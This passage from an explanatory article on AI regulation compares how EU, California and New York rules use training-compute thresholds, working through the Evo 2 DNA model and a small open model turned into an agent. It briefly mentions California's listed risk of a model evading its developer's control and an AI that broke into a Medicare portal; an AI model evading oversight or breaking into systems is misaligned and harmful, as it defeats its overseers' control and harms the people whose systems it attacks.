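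| New York's RAISE Act, as first passed | No | Over $10^{26}$ FLOP, with a separate rule for models trained on another's outputs | Computing cost over $100 million, or $5 million under the separate rule | Appears among the harms |
| *Statement on Superintelligence* | Yes, across essentially all cognitive tasks | None | None | None |

The state laws thus address agency through the harms they are meant to prevent. California's list of catastrophic risks includes a model evading its developer's control or committing a serious crime without meaningful human oversight. Only an agent could do these things, but the law applies to an agent only if its model is general and large enough.

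The reason is practical. Before releasing a model, a developer knows how much computing power it took, and an accountant can check the developer's revenue. But whether the model will work as an agent depends on tools and permissions that customers may add months later.

### A large biology model

Evo 2, a model from the American nonprofit Arc Institute, learned from DNA in 2025. It has 40 billion parameters and trained on about 9.3 trillion letters of genetic code, so by the formula it took about

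$$6 \times (4 \times 10^{10}) \times (9.3 \times 10^{12}) \approx 2.2 \times 10^{24} \text{ FLOP}$$

That is 22 times the EU's threshold for general-purpose models. But Evo 2 generates DNA sequences, which the Commission counts as neither language nor images, so it doesn't meet the Commission's criteria. One could argue that it is still general because it can do many different tasks in biology, from predicting whether a mutation is harmful to generating new sequences. The Commission's treatment of weather models suggests that it would reject this argument. The AI Act does list biological sequences among the inputs and outputs to consider when assessing systemic risk, but that assessment applies only to general-purpose models.

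If a company trained a similar model with 50 times as much compute, or about $1.1 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP, the model would exceed California's compute threshold. The company could still argue, probably correctly, that a program that outputs only genetic sequences isn't designed for general output. New York's original text would have covered the model if its compute had cost more than $100 million.

This leaves a gap in California's law, which lists expert-level help with a biological weapon as a catastrophic risk but may not cover a specialised program that could give such help. Preventing the misuse of biological design tools would then depend on other safeguards, such as the screening of DNA orders. A rule could also set a separate threshold for biology, as President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI did. It required developers to report models trained mainly on biological sequences with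 more than $10^{23}$ operations. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, a month before the Arc Institute announced Evo 2.

### A small general model in a loop

Training a language model with 3 billion parameters on 18 trillion tokens takes about $3.2 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP, so the EU would normally count the model as general-purpose. Its developer has to document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. If the model is free and open-source, most of the documentation duty does not apply. The EU presumes systemic risk only above about 30 times this much training compute, and the California and New York laws apply only above about 300 times as much.

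Somebody then downloads the model, gives it a browser and a command line, and runs it in a loop. This makes the model an agent without using any more training compute. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* (2025) explains that under the EU's rules, a person who modifies a model takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. Here, that would be about $10^{23}$ FLOP, so the person who turned the model into an agent doesn't take on those duties.

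A business that sells the resulting agent in the EU has duties as the provider of an AI system, and these depend largely on what the agent is used for. Software that ranks job applicants faces much stricter rules than software that sorts email. Ordinary law also applies, so breaking into a server is a crime whatever the size of the model used. But no threshold in the table above depends on whether a chat model has been made into an agent.

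Lawmakers assume that a model this small can't do catastrophic damage. That is reasonable for a single 3-billion-parameter model, which would be far less capable than the one that broke into the Medicare portal. The assumption becomes less reliable over time, because developers keep finding ways to get more ability out of the same amount of computing while the thresholds stay the same. The European Commission calls training compute an "imperfect proxy" and says it may change its approach.

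A regulator could write a test for agency by borrowing the criteria that Staufer and colleagues used for their index, such as write access to a computer. But the regulator would have to apply those criteria to whoever sets up the agent, and with an open model that could be anyone with a laptop.
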